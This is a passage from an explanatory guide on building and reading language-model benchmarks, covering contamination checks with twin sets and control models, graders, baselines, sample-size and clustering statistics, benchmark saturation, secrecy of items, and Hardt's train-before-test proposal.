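Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops on the twin set, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the largest drops was in a version of Mistral that did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on its reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this feedback leaked information about how to solve GSM8K. Comparing scores on a twin set can reveal such indirect effects but can't distinguish them from memorized answers.

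### Write the grader

A few lines of code can grade answers to the stock question, as with the jars. The tester should first try the code on replies whose correct grade is known, including a hedge such as "14 or 15".

A grader that requires a strict format can turn a test of counting into a test of formatting. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required a structured format, such as a particular kind of data file. They recommend testing the format on its own and letting the model try again if it gets only the format wrong. Free-form answers may need a model as judge, which 17.1% of the benchmarks used. People should then grade a sample of the same replies, including some from each model tested, to check whether the judge favors any model.

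### Set baselines for people and models

People should take the test under the matched conditions described earlier. The tester also needs a baseline that involves no skill. For the stock lists, this could be a program that always gives the last number in the text. If the program gets 30% right, a model that scores 35% has shown very little skill. *HouseholdBench* includes such a baseline, which predicts that nothing will change.

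For a twin set, the most important baseline is a control model trained before the public set appeared. Suppose model A and such a control get these scores:

| Model | Public set | Fresh twins | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 76% | 12 points |
| Control | 61% | 58% | 3 points |

The control's 3-point drop suggests that the twins are slightly harder. Subtracting it leaves the part of A's drop that needs another explanation:

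excess drop = (88 − 76) − (61 − 58) = 9 points

This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which may be wrong because A starts much higher. If it instead cuts both models' odds of a right answer by the same proportion, A would lose only 1.4 points to difficulty, and the excess would be 10.6. The two estimates are close, so the choice of assumption matters little here. It would matter much more if the control scored 5%, as an old model might on a modern test.

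The excess is an estimate of how far A's public score overstates its skill on new problems of the same kind. It could come from memorized answers or from the developer choosing whichever version of the model did best on the public set.

Current twin sets often lack a control. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a November 2026 rerun in which Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the changed tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Without results from a model that predates DeepSWE, nobody can tell how much of these drops, about 16 and 13 points, came from the changed tasks being harder. Both models still completed more than 60% of the changed tasks, which they can't have seen in that form.

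### Fix the harness

The prompt, tools, reasoning effort, limits and number of attempts must be fixed before the main run and be the same for the public and fresh items. A pilot on spare items can catch faults. For example, Zhang and colleagues noticed that the standard limit of 256 tokens was cutting off some models' reasoning, so they raised it to 1,000 for both sets.

Testers sometimes set the temperature to zero to get the same answer every time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this unless users will run the model that way. For example, if a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false items varies evenly from one-third to 1, it averages 67% at the normal temperature. At zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so it passes every item on which its chance was above one-half and scores 75%. That score no longer describes the model at its normal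 temperature. Asking each question several times reduces the noise without changing the setting.

### Decide the sample size

If each set in the twin example has 400 items, and all four scores vary independently, the standard error of the excess drop is:

standard error = √((0.88 × 0.12 + 0.76 × 0.24 + 0.61 × 0.39 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 400) ≈ 4.4 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.4 to 17.6 points. There is probably some excess, but it could be trivial or large. Detecting it also took some luck, because with 400 items, a true excess of 9 points would produce an interval that excludes zero only about 54% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the tester would need about 750 items per set.

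#### Pairing

Pairing makes the same items go further. If every twin has a specific original and both models answer both versions, the tester can calculate the excess drop for each pair and then average:

d = (A on original − A on twin) − (control on original − control on twin)

A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √400. A pair about a confusing topic tends to be hard in both versions and for both models, so much of its difficulty cancels out in d. In the independent calculation, an unlucky draw of confusing topics could lower one score without changing the other three. If the correlation between every two of the four results on a pair is 0.3, the interval narrows to between 1.8 and 16.2 points.

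GSM1k's problems have no specific originals, but a tester can still pair the models, since they answer the same questions. Miller recommends this for any comparison of two models, because it costs nothing extra. The formula for the number of items is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²/K + τ²/K) / δ²

δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and K is the number of attempts per item. ω² measures how much the gap between the models' true pass rates varies from item to item. σ² and τ² are the average variances from chance in a single answer by each model. The first two numbers allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

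Suppose both models' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items, with a correlation of 0.5. Then ω² is 1/12, and σ² and τ² are each 1/6. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,600 items with one attempt each, or about 1,000 with ten attempts each. Even unlimited attempts would require about 730 items. Miller gets 969 for that last case by using 1/9 for ω², although the paper's assumptions give 1/12. Miller's advice to aim for at least 1,000 items is still sensible.

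#### Variants of one template

A tester could reach 400 items quickly by writing 40 stock-list templates and filling each with ten sets of numbers. But a model that misreads one version will probably misread the other nine, so ten variants tell the tester much less than ten separate items. With m variants per template and a correlation r between their results, the number of independent items that would give the same precision is:

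effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is 0.5, the 400 items provide about as much information as 73 independent items. The margin on the excess drop in the example would grow from 8.6 points to about 20, and the result would no longer exclude zero.

Existing benchmarks have the same problem. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so DROP is roughly as informative as 1,000 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that standard errors from typical language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times those reported.

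One remedy is to draw whole templates at random, with all their variants, when estimating the error. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles pairing and clusters, so testers don't have to program the formulas. Using 400 templates with one variant each is better than using 40 with ten each, although 400 take far longer to write.

#### When a model makes no mistakes

If GPT-6.2 Astra got 300 stock lists right out of 300, its failure rate could still be 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing 300 independent trials in a row. More generally, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 flawless trials.

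Supporting the claim about 99% accuracy therefore requires roughly 300 different lists if the model makes no mistakes, and about 470 if it makes one. Three hundred attempts at a single list would show only that the model can handle that list.

### Run the test and analyze the errors

The tester should run both sets in the same few days, with their items mixed together, because a developer can change a model or its safety filters without notice. The tester should also finish the planned number of items before looking at the result. Someone who checks after every 50 items and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero will report many differences that aren't there.

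Running a test on a company's model also exposes the test, because the company receives every question. Zhang and colleagues thought companies were unlikely to train on these questions, but they held back some finished problems in case the others leaked. A much higher score on the used problems than on the held-back ones would later reveal a leak.

After checking for faulty items, the tester asks whether the errors fit the ability the test is meant to measure. Suppose a model gives the wrong number of red pens in stock. If its answer matches an earlier count of red pens, the model has probably mixed up old and new information. If it matches the count of blue pens, the model has confused two objects. An answer that is off by 10 suggests an arithmetic error.

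Control items can test these explanations. For example, one list could have 40 changes, only two of which concern red pens. If the model fails on this list as often as on one with 40 changes to red pens, it has trouble finding the right entries or handling the length of the text. The model would then have a real weakness, but the original claim that the weakness is in counting would be wrong.

### Publish and retire

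A report should include the claim, the harness, the intervals and the result for every item. Deciding whether to publish the items themselves is harder. Esposito and Zhang argue that open procedures make a benchmark more trustworthy but that publishing the items makes it easier to game, so they favor protected, changing pools of items under independent supervision. Outsiders then have to trust the people who hold the items, and the audits of coding benchmarks showed that many faults can survive even in public items.

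The GSM1k team published 50 examples and promised to release the rest when three open models of different origins reached 95%, or in June 2025 if that came first. This was a reasonable compromise because critics could eventually check every problem and the team couldn't keep postponing the release.

Questions chosen for their difficulty go out of date fast. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, selected questions that the models available on 24 August 2026 could only just pass. Seven weeks later, their difficulty matched the level of mid-ranked models rather than the top ones. The test still separated models well, with the best scoring 91 points higher than the worst.

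#### How benchmarks saturate

To find out what makes benchmarks last, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks. They compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

saturation = exp(−R²)

The result is close to 1 when the top five are practically tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning 0.7 or more. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% among those over five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

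The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on the formula. To keep huge test sets from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root, so 10,000 items count as 100. Scores of 90% and 85% on such a test differ far more than chance would explain, yet the formula gives a saturation of 0.32, which they class as moderate. When they used the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although the benchmarks' ranking changed little. They also report that larger tests saturate less, but this is partly because the formula uses the standard error, which is smaller for a larger test and so lowers its saturation for the same scores.

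#### What secrecy can and can't do

Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they conclude that hiding the items is not enough to keep a benchmark useful. The finding is weak evidence that secrecy makes no difference, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

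The conclusion is still plausible, because secrecy prevents only one cause of saturation, which is models memorizing the items. A model can still get better at the task, and developers can train it on similar puzzles once they know the format. Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI as a benchmark that had resisted saturation. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize had listed scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The same models scored between 91.3% and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, while Inkling 2 Mini scored 49.3%.

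When models tie near the top of a test whose items they couldn't have memorized, their scores are decent evidence that they can solve such items. A tie on public items might instead reflect memorization. Keeping test items private is therefore worth the trouble when the goal is to separate skill from memory, even if private tests saturate just as fast as public ones.

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test, for example once the top models are statistically tied. A retired test can still be used to check whether a new version of a model has lost an old skill.

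### Hardt's case for repairing benchmarks

Test designers have to keep replacing fresh items, which raises the question of whether benchmarking can work at all. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany who has written a new book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

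*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay by Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains why machine learning progressed even though researchers didn't lock test data away, as theory says they should, but put it online and competed over it for years. Hardt argues that model rankings carry over from one test to another even when scores don't. Image-recognition models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on the much larger ImageNet. The order held even on a set of noisy web pictures that researchers had made as different from ImageNet as they could.

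Language models broke this pattern because each developer chooses its own training data, so some models are better prepared for a given test. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) reports that newer models seemed to have an unfair advantage over older ones on MMLU, but not on HellaSwag or ARC, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. When the researchers rewrote those two tests as multiple-choice questions in MMLU's style, the same advantage appeared. The newer models were probably better at the format, since memorized MMLU answers couldn't have helped them on other tests.

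Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same practice material for the task before testing it. After this training, some families of models lost their apparent lead. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) found in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that equal preparation also made conflicting rankings from different benchmarks agree.

Equal preparation doesn't erase answers that a model has memorized, so the test still needs fresh items. It also requires permission to train the model, which outsiders often don't have for the leading commercial ones. And it measures how good a model could become with practice, whereas a customer usually wants to know how the released version performs today. The method could still be very useful for diagnosing a failure. If a model fails the stock lists but passes new ones after a little practice, it may have failed only because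 the format was unfamiliar. The tester would have to check this with lists in a different layout, since the practice could also have taught the model a shortcut.

Hardt is less hopeful about two other problems. The first is that combining many tasks into one ranking makes the result fragile, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change which strong model comes first. The second is grading answers that people can no longer judge easily. Models used as judges favor their own answers, and Hardt writes that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of answers that people grade.

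Hardt's argument is also mainly about rankings. Two tests can put ten models in the same order while the best model fails 1% of the items on one and 20% on the other. The order can be enough for a buyer choosing between models, but someone looking for a model's limits needs the failure rate and the failed items, which Hardt says don't carry over between tests.
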